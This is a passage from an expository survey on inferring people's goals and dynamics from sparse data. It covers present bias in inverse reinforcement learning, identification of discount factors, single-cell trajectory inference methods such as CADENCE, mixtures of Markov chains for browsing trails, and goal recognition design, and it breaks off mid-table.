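Ignoring present bias can also lead to serious mistakes about a person's goals, as Steinhardt and Evans show with a simulated example. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work gives her a reward of −1, and finishing brings a later reward $R$ that shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. An IRL program must infer $R$ from a daily record of whether she works or relaxes. A fully rational Alice would do the task on the first day or never, because she gains nothing by waiting.

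A present-biased Alice can care about the task and still put it off. Suppose $R$ is 3 and she halves the value of everything in the future. Working today is then worth $-1+1.5=0.5$ to her, while working tomorrow seems worth $-0.5+1.5=1$. She waits, and faces the same comparison each day until the ninth, when she can no longer put the work off and does it.

Steinhardt and Evans ran two versions of the program on a case like this. The first assumed that Alice was rational apart from random mistakes. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to $R$ being too small to justify the work, meaning that she didn't care about the paper. When she finished on the last day, the estimate only returned to roughly where it had started, because the model could account for the whole sequence only as random behaviour. The second version allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never assigned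 a high probability to her not caring.

The second version works well because all nine observations are of Alice. With pooled data, the same flexibility can lead to a false diagnosis. Suppose that half of a population has a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and half has 0.5. Each person makes a single choice between some amount now and a reward of 1 after $t$ years, and the immediate amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A person waits if the amount on offer is less than $\delta^t$, so the overall share who wait is the average of $0.9^t$ and $0.5^t$. Here is that share next to the predictions of two composite agents, both chosen to match the one-year figure:

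| Delay | People who wait | Exponential composite | Hyperbolic composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 years | 53% | 49% | 54% |
| 3 years | 43% | 34% | 44% |
| 5 years | 31% | 17% | 32% |

If a program fits one discount function to everyone, the hyperbola will fit best and people will appear present-biased, although nobody is. A savings app that relied on this result might lock away an impatient person's money to protect them from a change of mind that would never happen.

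The mistake shows up when both rewards are in the future. If people choose between an amount in one year and a reward of 1 in two years, the hyperbolic composite predicts that 77% will wait, but the true figure is still 70%. A program could also avoid the mistake by allowing for two types of exponential discounter, which would fit every figure exactly. Records of everyday behaviour may contain few choices between two future rewards, since they mostly show what people did with the options immediately available to them.

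The softmax rule is also a problem because it depends on the difference between discounted values, which shrinks as both rewards move further into the future. For a person with a discount factor of 0.9, the rule gives a 91% chance of choosing 13.7 next year over 10 now, but only a 69% chance if both rewards are ten years further away. In a crowd of exponential discounters who choose without error, the share choosing the later reward would not change. Pennesi (2021), in *Intertemporal discrete choice*, shows that this standard model conflicts with a condition called weak stationarity, and argues for a different model of random choice.

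### Why choices alone do not reveal the discount factor

So far, the choices have involved known rewards at known dates. Usually the analyst has to infer the rewards as well. Consider a student who studies rather than works with probability $p$. Under the softmax rule,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=u+\delta F,$$

where $u$ is how much more she enjoys studying than working today, and $F$ is how much better she expects her future to be if she studies. Suppose that she studies 73% of the time, which makes the left side about 1, and that $F$ is 4. A discount factor of 0.9 then implies that $u$ is −2.6, so she dislikes studying and does it for the sake of the future. A factor of 0.25 implies that she is indifferent to it. With a factor of 0, she enjoys studying and gives no thought to the future.

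Magnac and Thesmar (2002) prove this for a general class of models in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*. For any discount factor, any distribution of the random influences on choice, and any values for one reference option, exactly one set of values for the other options reproduces the data. They note that Charles Manski had already shown that a model of someone who ignores the future can match any model of someone who plans ahead. A long-term goal is therefore never necessary to explain the choices. The result also applies to IRL, because these economic models and the softmax version of IRL are mathematically the same, as Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*.

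The problem is worse when the records don't show which type of person made each choice. Magnac and Thesmar consider a population of two types with different tastes. Even an analyst who knows the discount factor and the distribution of the random influences could attribute almost any behaviour to one type, within limits set by the overall choice frequencies.

Many economists assume a discount factor, such as 0.95. To estimate it, they need something that changes a person's future payoffs but not the current ones. Abbring and Daljord (2020) discuss an example from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*. Under one schedule for prescription drugs, patients paid 25% of the cost while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and the full cost from there up to $5,726. A patient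 who looks ahead starts to cut back as spending nears $2,510, even though today's prescription still costs the same, while one who ignores the future cuts back only after passing that threshold. Loyalty points at petrol stations work similarly, because a driver who is close to a reward has more reason to fill up today, although the petrol is no more useful.

Abbring and Daljord prove that variation of this kind usually only narrows the discount factor to a finite number of values, if one excludes values very close to 1. Researchers had often assumed that it identifies a single value. In one of their examples, the same choices fit discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95. The discount factor also affects how much the person's future prospects differ between the two situations being compared. Someone who cares a lot about the future can therefore respond as weakly as someone who cares little, if the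 difference in their prospects is smaller.

Some problems do have a single solution. When a bus company replaces an engine, the mileage goes back to zero, so what happens afterwards doesn't depend on the old engine's condition. This removes the part of the calculation that allows several answers. But the analyst still needs two mileages at which running the bus costs the same today, and Abbring and Daljord consider that questionable for buses.

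The method also assumes that everyone has the same discount factor, so Ben-Porath's ambiguity applies here too. If pooled Medicare records show spending slowing moderately before the threshold, everyone may be moderately patient, or half may look ahead to the end of the year and half may consider only today.

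## Cells measured once and the recovery of their paths

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules in a cell, which shows how active each gene is. Laboratories can do this for tens of thousands of cells, but the procedure destroys them, so biologists can't return to the same cell the way economists can usually return to some of the same people. Biologists would also like to know how cells change, for example how a stem cell in the bone marrow turns into one kind of blood cell rather than another. Sampling on several dates doesn't show this directly, because it produces repeated cross-sections rather than a panel. As Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Integrating Dynamical Systems Modeling with Spatiotemporal scRNA-Seq Data Analysis*, each date brings different cells, so the data show how the population shifts but not how any one cell changes.

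Biologists call the mature type that a cell will become its fate, though a cell has no goals. Predicting one cell's fate from measurements of other cells is similar to predicting where one person will end up from short records of other people.

### Counting what flows in and out

Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018), in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*, start from an equation that any such inference has to satisfy:

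$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial t}=-\nabla\cdot(c\,v)+R\,c.$$

A cell's state $x$ is the list of its gene activities, and $c(x,t)$ is the density of cells in that state at time $t$. The velocity $v(x)$ is the average direction and speed at which cells in state $x$ change. The net rate of entry $R(x)$ is the rate at which cells appear through division or arrival minus the rate at which they die or leave. In the equation, the number of cells in any small region of states changes by what flows in, minus what flows out, plus the net entries.

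A snapshot gives only $c$. To work out $v$, the analyst must also know how fast the population is changing and where cells enter and leave.

The same bookkeeping works for worlds A and B, the two invented populations in which half the people study and half work. Neither population changes, so the left side is zero. In both, new entrants replace 10% of the population each year. In world A, everybody enters as a student and leaves as a worker, so 10% of the population must move from studying to working each year. In world B, 5% enter as students and 5% leave as students, so the net flow between the two activities is zero. One snapshot and a register of what people were doing when they joined and left would be enough to distinguish the two worlds, without following anybody.

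This improves on the snapshot alone, but only if the register is correct. If an analyst wrongly assumed that people enter as workers and leave as students, the same snapshot would imply a flow in the opposite direction. Weinreb and colleagues make this point about cells, whose entry and exit points are often uncertain.

The flow is also only a net figure. In world A, the 10% might be the difference between 30% who move into work and 20% who move back, just as the small gain in the poll hid larger movements both ways. Weinreb and colleagues note that $v$ need not describe any individual cell, since a slow average drift can come from cells moving fast in many directions.

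### A ring that may be turning

Imagine that the possible states form a ring, that cells are spread evenly around it, and that none enter or leave. The density never changes. If $\theta$ is the position on the ring, the balance equation becomes

$$\frac{d(c\,v)}{d\theta}=0,$$

and any constant $v$ satisfies it. The cells may be standing still, or all of them may be going round clockwise or anticlockwise, at one lap an hour or one lap a year. Half may be going each way. Every snapshot will look the same in all these cases, however many cells it contains and however many snapshots the biologist takes. Real cells do go round in circles, because a dividing cell passes through a regular cycle.

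Knowing the entries and exits doesn't remove this ambiguity. Let ten cells an hour enter at the top of the ring and ten leave at the bottom. The flows down the two sides must then add up to ten:

| Down the right side | Down the left side | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 12 | −2 (upwards) | 10 |

A cell that has just entered is equally likely to go either way in the first row but always goes right in the second. In general, adding any flow $u$ with $\nabla\cdot(cu)=0$ to $v$ leaves the snapshot unchanged.

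### Choosing an answer by assumption

To get a single answer, Weinreb and colleagues assume that cells move like marbles on a landscape, downhill on average but with random jostling. A path around a ring can't run downhill the whole way, so this assumption rules out circulation and, in the example, selects the row with five cells on each side. They also assume that a cell's measured state contains everything relevant to its future. Their method, population balance analysis, also assumes that the population is unchanging and uses earlier research for the rates at which cells enter and leave it.

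The method links each sampled cell to the cells most similar to it. It then uses the entry and exit rates to calculate a height $V_i$ for every cell $i$, and gives a step from cell $i$ to a neighbouring cell $j$ the probability

$$P(i\to j)\;\propto\;e^{(V_i-V_j)/D},$$

where $D$ is the assumed amount of noise. Many random walks along these links give the probability that a cell in a given state ends up as each mature type.

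In a simulation with 200 cells and two possible fates, the predicted fate probabilities had a correlation above 0.96 with the true ones when the analyst supplied the correct noise and entry rates. With fivefold errors in those inputs, the correlation could fall to about 0.77, although the estimated order of events was less affected. Weinreb and colleagues then simulated a gene circuit whose activity cycles until the cell escapes towards one of two fates. The method identified the cells that had already escaped, but could not predict the fates of those still cycling at all. Cycling that had little to do with a cell's fate reduced accuracy much less.

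They also applied the method to 3,803 blood-forming cells from mice. Other laboratories had isolated 12 kinds of these cells and watched what they grew into. For 11 kinds, the predicted shares of each fate correlated with the experimental results at 0.91. For the remaining kind, the prediction disagreed with the original experiment but agreed with more recent ones. This is a strong result, but it compares averages over groups of similar cells, so it doesn't test the prediction for any single cell.

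A landscape implies that any two genes influence each other equally. Real networks often break this rule, for instance when one gene switches on a second that switches the first off. Weinreb and colleagues call it a paradox that a model can describe realistically where cells go while being unrealistic about why. Similarly, a model that correctly forecasts a person's behaviour may still be wrong about their motive.

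### Reading a fate from a cell's relatives

Sequencing destroys a cell, but biologists can partly get around this by using its relatives. They insert a DNA barcode that each cell passes on to its descendants, let the cells divide, then sequence some members of each family early and others later. The later relatives show what the early ones would probably have become. In *Single-cell lineage capture across genomic modalities with CellTag-multi*, for example, researchers sequenced half of their barcoded mouse cells after 60 hours and the rest on the fifth day.

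In *Lineage tracing on transcriptional landscapes links state to fate during differentiation*, Weinreb, Rodriguez-Fraticelli and colleagues used barcodes of this kind to test several methods of inferring paths from snapshots. They found evidence of strong early biases towards particular fates that depended on properties RNA sequencing does not detect. Two cells can therefore look alike in the data but already be heading for different fates. The CellTag-multi experiment measured how tightly each cell packs its DNA to find some of the missing information.

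More ambitious experiments record cell ancestry throughout an animal. *Comprehensive Lineage Tracing Maps the Landscape of Cell Fate Decisions* reconstructs family trees for 16 mouse embryos from more than 1.4 million cells, covering about three quarters of cell divisions. Researchers can't do anything similar with people, who don't split into near-copies that can be followed separately. The nearest substitute for such a copy is another person with a similar background.

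### When the population is still changing

Until recently, researchers believed that they had to know the amount of noise before they could infer a landscape from snapshots. Guan, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Flow SDEs Have Unique Transient Population Dynamics*, prove that this is unnecessary if the population is still changing. In their model,

$$dX_t=-\nabla\Psi(X_t)\,dt+\sigma\,dW_t,$$

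a cell's state $X_t$ drifts down the landscape $\Psi$, while $dW_t$ adds random steps whose size depends on $\sigma$. Given the whole distribution of states at every moment, both the drift and the noise are identified if and only if that distribution changes over time.

One of their examples shows what goes wrong when it doesn't change. Take two processes that pull every cell towards zero:

$$dX_t=-X_t\,dt+dW_t,\qquad dY_t=-10\,Y_t\,dt+\sqrt{10}\,dW_t.$$

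The second process is the first run at ten times the speed. Once either has settled down, its cells form a bell curve around zero with a variance of ½, so the speed can't be recovered from that curve. But if all the cells start at 2, their average after 0.1 units of time is 1.81 in the first process and 0.74 in the second.

The proof starts by assuming that two different processes gave the same sequence of snapshots. Subtracting one population's equation from the other's cancels the rate of change, which is the same in both, and leaves the equation of a third process. Every snapshot is an equilibrium of this third process. Guan and colleagues show that it can have at most one equilibrium, so all the snapshots must have been identical.

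They also show that a wrong guess about the noise can lead an analyst to infer forces that don't exist. When no force acts on the cells, they spread out through random steps alone. An analyst who assumes too much noise expects them to spread faster than they do, and so infers a force that pulls them together. One who assumes too little infers a force that pushes them apart. Similarly, if an IRL program assumes that people choose more randomly than they do, it will overestimate the strength of their preferences to account for how consistently they choose.

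Nobody observes a population at every moment, so Guan and colleagues add a result for populations observed only on separate dates. Three distinct snapshots are enough, with probability 1, to identify the true process in a countable list of candidates, such as every model that a computer can represent. The candidates must have smooth landscapes and share the same starting distribution, and the dates must be random within successive intervals. Each snapshot must also show the complete distribution. With a finite sample of cells, two similar candidates could still be very hard to tell apart.

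The theorem has no term for entry and exit, and it assumes the landscape. In *Beyond Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Malysheva (2026) drop the landscape assumption and examine what remains undetermined when the noise is known. If the rule of motion can change over time, then under mild conditions any smoothly changing population can be explained without circulation. So when a model without circulation fits the snapshots well, that is no evidence that circulation is absent.

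Snapshots reveal more about how cells move if one unchanging rule has to explain the snapshots from every date. Rotating a round cloud of cells doesn't change how it looks, but rotating an elongated cloud changes the direction it points. Even then, a turn of 10 degrees between snapshots looks exactly like a turn of 190 degrees, because half a turn leaves an ellipse unchanged.

Nguyen and Malysheva also calculate how many dates are needed to rule out every hidden circulation that a polynomial can describe. If a cell's state has $m$ dimensions, at least $m$ dates are needed. This result applies to bell-shaped clouds that change shape in a sufficiently varied way, and it assumes the observer knows both the density and its rate of change on each date. Even in this favourable case, twenty independent measurements per person would require at least twenty dates. If the population has stopped changing,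 further dates add no information.

### CADENCE and the use of context

All these methods infer a rule for a population. *Learning Individual Dynamics from Sparse Cross-Sectional Snapshots* (Lagemann, Lagemann and colleagues, 2026) aims to recover individual paths, even when each individual appears in the data only once. Its method, CADENCE, uses background information that doesn't change, called context. For a patient, this might include sex and genetic variants. A patient at a late stage of a disease then stands in for the future of an early-stage patient with a similar context.

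In the model, individual $i$ has a hidden state $z$ that follows

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=h(z,t,c_i;w_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the context and $w_i$ is a set of numbers that determines how this individual changes. Each measurement is a function of the hidden state.

Lagemann and colleagues first prove that infinitely many models fit the same snapshots. Relabelling the hidden states in any smooth, reversible way, and adjusting the rest of the model to compensate, gives a model that reproduces the data just as well. This does not change the forecasts, just as a weather model gives the same forecast in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The ring is a more serious problem because a still ring and a turning one imply different futures for the same cell, and relabelling cannot convert one into the other.

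To identify the paths, Lagemann and colleagues add several assumptions. Two of them carry most of the weight for individuals:

- Shared dynamics: individuals fall into groups, and everyone in a group has the same $w$.
- Revealing context: the context alone determines which group an individual belongs to.

They also assume that mixing a limited number of typical patterns in different proportions can approximate every group's $w$, and that the possible rules of motion belong to a family with finitely many parameters. Finally, they assume that within a group, different values of $w$ always produce different sequences of snapshots.

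Under these assumptions, Lagemann and colleagues prove that each group's $w$ is identified, apart from a small approximation error. Context sorts the individuals into groups. Measurements at different dates show how each group's distribution changes, and the final assumption ensures that only one $w$ fits. That assumption excludes the ring problem by definition. They expect it to hold naturally if the observation times are varied enough, but it fails for individuals spread evenly around a ring, whatever the dates.

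The theorem identifies a rule for each group. CADENCE constructs an individual's path by starting at that individual's measurement and running the group's rule forward. Only the starting point comes from the individual, and the rest of the path is based on what other members of the group were doing at later dates.

### How CADENCE learns, and how well

Training has two stages. First, a neural network learns to translate each measurement into a hidden state, and the researchers then freeze it. In the second stage, another network, the router, turns each context into a blend of typical patterns, and the program adjusts these patterns until the rule of motion fits. It can do this in two ways:

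| Data | What the program compares |
|---|---|
| One observation each | The predicted distribution for each pattern at time $t$, with the distribution of similar individuals observed near $t$ |
| Some later observations of the same individuals | Each individual's predicted state, with the state actually observed |

Only the second comparison checks a prediction against the same individual. It needs a short panel, which can be far more informative than any cross-section, as in worlds A and B.

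Lagemann and colleagues do not specify which benchmarks used which kind of data. In describing the tests, they mention a single measurement per individual, but elsewhere in the paper "sparse" data means up to three. They also list difficulties with optimisation in the strictly cross-sectional case as a problem for future work. The figures below should therefore not count as proof that one observation per individual is enough.

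The table gives the average error in predicting individual paths in five simulations. It compares CADENCE with the best competing method trained on snapshots and the best one trained on complete paths.

| Simulation | CADENCE | Best rival, snapshots | Best rival, complete paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM1, simple system with subgroups | 2.05 | 27.47 | 3.29 |
| BM2, epidemic | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.000 |
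| BM3, simple physical or ecological system | 0.097 | 1.32 | 0.142 |
| BM4, gene activity | 0.061 | 0.072 | 0.002 |
| BM5, system close to chaos | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.074 |

The results for BM1 and BM3 are impressive, since CADENCE had smaller errors than methods trained on complete paths. On the other benchmarks, training on complete paths helped a lot. Lagemann and colleagues write that CADENCE beats all the methods trained on snapshots, but one of those did slightly better on the epidemic and matched the overall distribution of gene activity better in BM4. The other snapshot methods learn one flow for the whole population, so CADENCE's advantage over them comes partly from having the context and partly from how it uses it.

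In BM1, the router assigned 94% of individuals to the right subgroup from the context alone, so the context in that simulation must be almost enough to identify the subgroup. The assumption that context reveals the subgroup was therefore nearly true, and the test cannot show how CADENCE performs when that assumption is false. When Lagemann and colleagues switched the router off, performance fell sharply.

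The hardest test used real blood-forming cells from Weinreb and colleagues' barcoding experiments, in which the barcodes showed what each family of cells became. CADENCE predicted which of two mature types would result with 67.8% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for the best specialised method. That is a clear improvement, but CADENCE still got about one cell in three wrong with only two possible answers. Some of these errors may be unavoidable because RNA sequencing misses some fate biases.

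### What carries over to people

For an online service, entry and exit correspond to users joining and leaving. Services usually know when users joined, but they often have to guess whether someone who stopped visiting had reached a goal, given it up or moved to a competitor. Suppose 100 beginners join a language app every month. After a year, 30 of each hundred have become advanced speakers, and the other 70 have left without making progress. A snapshot would show only advanced speakers among those who joined a year ago. CADENCE has no term for departures, so it would predict that every beginner becomes advanced. The balance equation, with the correct exit rate, would account for the 70 who left.

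Circulation corresponds to habits that people return to. If the shares of users reading news and watching videos never change, everyone may still be alternating between the two. This is the same ambiguity that Ben-Porath raised about working women, and a method that rules out circulation resolves it by assumption. People have a great advantage over cells because observing them doesn't destroy them. A second observation soon after the first, before anyone could have gone halfway round the cycle, shows whether people are moving and in which direction. A record of a few minutes may be long enough to show this for a fast habit, but not for a career.

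For slow changes, the person who stands in for someone's future must be older or further along, which brings back the problem of separating the effects of age and generation. CADENCE can include birth year in the context, but then a 50-year-old no longer counts as similar to a 20-year-old, and nobody born in the same year as the 20-year-old has reached 50 yet.

Differences in goals would also have to appear in the context. In a group of students with the same age, schooling and family background, half might want a job and the other half might want to keep studying for life. CADENCE gives them all the same rule. Two students whose current measurements also match get the same predicted path, even if they want different things.

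The result can be more misleading if their measurements differ. Suppose the only measurement is weekly hours of study, which range from 20 to 40 and are unrelated to anyone's goals. Five years later, half of the students have jobs and hardly study, while the rest study as much as before. Under a smooth rule with a single measurement, two paths cannot cross, because people who met at the same point would have the same future. To reproduce the later distribution, the rule has to send the half who study least today into work and keep the others studying. It would match that distribution almost perfectly but predict the right outcome for only half of the students.

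Follow-up observations of the same students would reveal the error but not correct it. Without information to distinguish the two aims, the program would reduce its average error by again predicting the composite agent, roughly a person who studies half as much as before.

Lagemann and colleagues acknowledge that if the context lacks the decisive information, CADENCE may describe only how the population moves as a whole. They think it reasonable to expect that a rich enough context will contain that information. This may often be true for a disease that depends on measurable biology, but it is less likely for long-term goals, since siblings with almost the same background regularly want different things. An analyst who has several observations of each person can sometimes find types that cannot be identified from context. With only one observation, the context would have to include something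 close to the goal itself, such as the person's own answer to a question about it.

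## Browsing trails and how long each record must be

Several observations of each person can reveal types that no background information would show. Websites and apps collect huge numbers of such observations by recording the pages or screens a user passes through on every visit. Computer scientists call these records trails, and most are short.

The usual model for a trail is a Markov chain, which has a set of states, such as the pages of a site, and a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The next state depends only on the current one, so a user on the sports page is as likely to go to the weather page after arriving from the home page as after arriving from the news. A single chain fitted to everybody's trails describes a composite agent. A mixture of Markov chains allows for several types of user, each with its own table. It is used when nobody has recorded which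 type of user left which trail. Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains*, trace the idea to a 1955 study of how workers moved between jobs.

*On Mixtures of Markov Chains* (Gupta, Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2016) gives the example of a maps app. Some people open it to find a nearby business, some to get directions, and some to see where they are. They never state their purpose, but swipe, type and zoom until they are satisfied. If each purpose has its own Markov chain, recovering the mixture would show what people use the app for.

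### Why two observations are too few

The simplest case has only two possible actions. Suppose each user of a news site has a fixed probability of opening the sports page on any visit, whatever they did on earlier visits. In a balanced population, half the users have a probability of 0.2 and half have 0.8. In a lopsided population, 30% have a probability of 0.958 and 70% have 0.304.

| Share of users who open the sports page | Balanced | Lopsided |
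|---|---|---|
| On one visit | 50% | 50% |
| On both of two visits | 34% | 34% |
| On all of three visits | 26.0% | 28.3% |

With two visits per user, the populations look the same no matter how many users the site has. A third visit per user makes it possible to tell them apart, given enough users. The standard error of the last row is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 users and 0.4 points with 10,000.

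Three visits are needed because a population of two types has three unknowns, two probabilities and one share. As with the women's work histories, each extra observation adds one more average, so three visits give three averages. Every further type adds a probability and a share, so $L$ types require at least $2L-1$ visits in each record, or at least nineteen for ten types.

The analyst also has to know that there are two types. A third population, in which 18% of users never open the sports page, 18% always do, and the other 64% do so half the time, gives the same 50%, 34% and 26% as the balanced population. A fourth visit would distinguish the two populations, since 22% of users in the third would open the page all four times, compared with 20.6% in the balanced one.

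### Three pages in a row

Browsing offers many more possible actions than yes or no, so each step can reveal more. For a mixture of $L$ chains on $n$ states, the probability of seeing the trail $i\to j\to k$ is

$$p(i,j,k)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}s_i^{\ell}\,M^{\ell}(i,j)\,M^{\ell}(j,k).$$

Here $s_i^\ell$ is the probability that a trail follows chain $\ell$ and starts in state $i$, and $M^\ell(i,j)$ is that chain's probability of moving from $i$ to $j$. With six states and three chains, there are 107 unknown numbers. Two-page trails have only 35 independent frequencies, but three-page trails have 215.

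Three pages are so informative because we can compare people who reached the same middle page from different pages. Suppose half of the people looking at a map in the app are travellers and half are browsers. Of the travellers, 80% got to the map by typing an address, and 80% go on to ask for directions, however they got there. For browsers, both figures are 20%. Overall, 68% of those who typed an address ask for directions, compared with 32% of those who didn't. If everyone followed a single chain, these two percentages would be equal, because the next step would depend only on the current page. A link between the page before and the page after therefore shows that there is more than one type of user.

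This works only if each person really follows a Markov chain. Typing an address might make people want directions, in which case a single type of user, whose choices depend on earlier steps, would produce the same figures. This is the old problem of telling heterogeneity from state dependence, and the model resolves it by assumption. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour is rarely Markovian. Miles and Webber (2024), in *Dynamical mixture modeling with fast, automatic determination of Markov chains*, mention parents in Nanjing, China, who are unlikely to travel to their child's school more than twice a day. Whether a parent goes there next depends on how often they have already been that day, which a Markov chain ignores.

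### How the algorithm works

For every middle state $j$, the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues starts from a table of how often each state comes before $j$ and each state comes after it. With $L$ chains, this table is the sum of $L$ simpler tables, one for each chain. The algorithm separates them in four steps:

1. It breaks each table into $L$ components by singular value decomposition, a standard technique of linear algebra. The chains are still blended in these components, in a different way for each table.
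2. It uses the overlap between tables. A move from $i$ to $j$ is a way into $j$ and also a way out of $i$, so its probability under each chain has to agree in both tables. This reduces all the unknown blends to a single one.
3. It compares how often the chains start in different states. Because these proportions differ from chain to chain, the comparison separates the chains.
4. It uses the frequencies of two-page trails to set the scale of the probabilities.

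The result is a set of unnamed chains in no particular order. An analyst still has to look at the probabilities and decide, for example, that one chain resembles the browsing of people who want directions.

Gupta and colleagues prove that the exact frequencies of three-page trails determine the mixture under three conditions. There must be at least twice as many states as chains, every chain must have a nonzero chance of starting in every state, and the chains must be "well-distributed", a technical condition on how they differ. Chains with randomly chosen transition probabilities are well-distributed with probability 1.

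Real websites, however, are not random. Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains with Quality Guarantees*, note that the phone version of a site may have no direct link between two sections, which splits a user's chain into disconnected parts. In their example, the original algorithm blended two chains and gave positive probabilities to some moves whose true probability was zero. Their method handles many such cases but still requires twice as many states as chains.

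By this rule, two chains need at least four states, so the theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no behaviour. Three visits were enough on the news site only because a user's earlier visits didn't affect the next one.

### Survey waves and clicks

Economists have a similar result for panel data. In *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009) study how many periods of data are needed to identify the types of people in a population from their repeated choices. In a simple case, three periods are enough if people's measured circumstances take at least as many different values as there are types, and the types respond differently enough when those circumstances change. For example, a rise in childcare prices might lead one type of parent to stop working but have little effect on another. The result also assumes that circumstances change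 in the same way for every type.

Kasahara and Shimotsu show that six periods can be enough to distinguish types of people when each choice depends on the previous choice but not on earlier ones, and the rules governing choices don't change over time. An annual survey would need to follow the same people for at least five years to record six periods. A user can click through six pages in a minute, but those clicks can only distinguish types that behave differently within a minute.

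### When the number of types is unknown

The original algorithm requires the number of chains as input. Spaeh and Tsourakakis estimate it from the sizes of the components in each table. Three chains should produce three large components, with the rest close to zero, so they look for the sharpest drop. They tested this on five simulated chains. As they made two pairs increasingly alike, the method eventually suggested only three chains. Two groups of people with slightly different habits may therefore end up as one type with habits somewhere in between.

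Miles and Webber start with more chains than they expect to need and use a method that empties the extra ones. In one simulation, the method correctly found four chains from only 100 trails. The simulation had three states, too few for the theorem about three-page trails to apply, but each trail was 30 steps long.

The time spent on each page can also help to tell users apart. Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2023), in *Markovletics*, study chains in continuous time, where each state has its own rates of leaving for the other states. In practice, an observer checks the state at regular intervals. If the intervals are too short, almost nothing changes between checks, and if they are too long, the observer misses visits to other pages in between. They find that the best method depends on the length of the trails:

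| Length of each trail | What an analyst can do |
|---|---|
| Three observations | Recover the chains from pooled trails, if they differ in every state |
| Long enough for each user to settle into typical behaviour | Group the trails by how often they visit each state |
| Very long | Learn a chain from one person's trail alone |

Only in the last case can the analyst do without other people's data.

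### From the mixture to one person

Even an analyst who knows the mixture exactly may not know which type a particular person belongs to. Suppose a user in the balanced population opens the sports page on two of three visits. The chance of this is $3\times0.2^2\times0.8=9.6\%$ for a user who opens it with probability 0.2 on each visit, and $3\times0.8^2\times0.2=38.4\%$ for one who opens it with probability 0.8. Since the types are equally common, there is still a 20% chance that this user is the type who rarely reads about sport.

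In the lopsided population, the same record suggests low interest. The keen type there almost never skips the sports page, so a user who skipped it once has an 80% chance of belonging to the less interested type. An analyst with only two visits per user can't tell which population this is, and so can't tell whether the record suggests high or low interest.

Longer records reduce the uncertainty. The next table shows how often an analyst who knows the balanced population exactly would still assign a user to the wrong type:

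| Visits per user | Users assigned to the wrong type |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 9 | 2.0% |
| 13 | 0.7% |

Miles and Webber prove a general limit of this kind. For two equally common types that are equally hard to mistake for each other, any method of assigning people will be wrong at least $\tfrac14e^{-D}$ of the time. The divergence $D$ measures how much more probable a trail is, on average, under the chain that produced it than under the other chain. It grows roughly in proportion to the length of the trail. They derive from this a rule of thumb that doubling the length squares the error rate, for example from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. The rule underestimates the visits needed for the short records in the table, where going from 10% to 1% takes about four times as many.

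Lee and colleagues show that classifying almost everybody correctly requires records whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of people. In the balanced population, an analyst would need roughly fifty visits from each of a million users to expect no more than about one mistake. Adding users improves the estimate of the mixture but does not help classify any one of them.

### Ten listeners on Last.fm

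Researchers often test on data from the music service Last.fm because they can hide who listened to what and then check the answers. Gupta and colleagues took the ten heaviest users in a public data set, treated each as a separate chain on 25 music genres, and cut each user's history into 3,000 three-step trails. The task was to work out which user had produced each trail. Miles and Webber report an error rate of 90% for ten users, which is no better than guessing.

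They ran their own similar test with 100 genres and longer trails. The error was 45% with 100 steps and 30% with 250. By the rule of thumb, 200 steps should already have reduced it to about 20%. Most mistakes involved four users with similar tastes, so the most similar pairs of people limit accuracy, even if the others are easy to tell apart.

Recovering the chains themselves also takes a great many three-step trails. In simulations with six states and three chains, Gupta and colleagues used up to about a billion. Their algorithm beat expectation-maximisation, the standard method, which repeatedly guesses which chain each trail came from and then updates the chains. On the Last.fm data it was slightly less accurate but much faster. Spaeh and Tsourakakis found that with 20 states and three chains, 100 million trails worked about as well as knowing the exact frequencies, but a million left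 enough noise to worsen the original algorithm's results. Large internet companies may well have this many trails, but most researchers do not.

### Types of behaviour and types of goal

A mixture model sorts people by how they behave, but people who behave differently may want the same thing. When Miles and Webber applied their method to 248 runners in a 24-hour world championship, they found that 70% kept a fairly steady pace, 25% started fast and slowed considerably, and the rest ran erratically. Presumably nearly all wanted to run as far as possible. Similarly, the chains in *Markovletics* describe how basketball teams pass the ball, and the different patterns are different ways of trying to score.

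People with different goals may also behave in the same way for a long time. Researchers in automated planning have a measure for this, called worst-case distinctiveness, which Sarah Keren and colleagues introduced in 2014. It is the largest number of actions that an agent can take without revealing its goal. For two goals $G'$ and $G''$,

$$\mathrm{wcd}(G',G'')=\max\{\,n:\text{some } n \text{ actions begin both a plan for } G' \text{ and a plan for } G''\,\}.$$

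With more than two goals, the measure takes the pair that is hardest to distinguish.

*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid. The robot starts in the middle of the bottom row, and its goal is one of the two top corners. Each corner is four squares up and two to the side, so the shortest route takes six moves. If the robot goes straight up first, its first four moves fit both goals, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. If it starts by moving left, it reveals its goal with that first move.

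An observer who controls the environment can shorten the ambiguous stretch. Preventing the robot from moving up from its starting square lowers the measure to 0, because its first move then has to be left or right. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to agents that plan imperfectly, including present-biased ones. It also reports experiments in which redesigned environments made real people's goals easier to recognise. In a simulated kitchen, where the observer has to work out which soup a cook is making, moving the ingredients can make the recipe clear earlier.

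For long-term goals, the shared stretch may take up most of the plan. Consider the pages that two students visit:

| Step | Student who wants a job | Student who wants a research career |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Course notes | Course notes |
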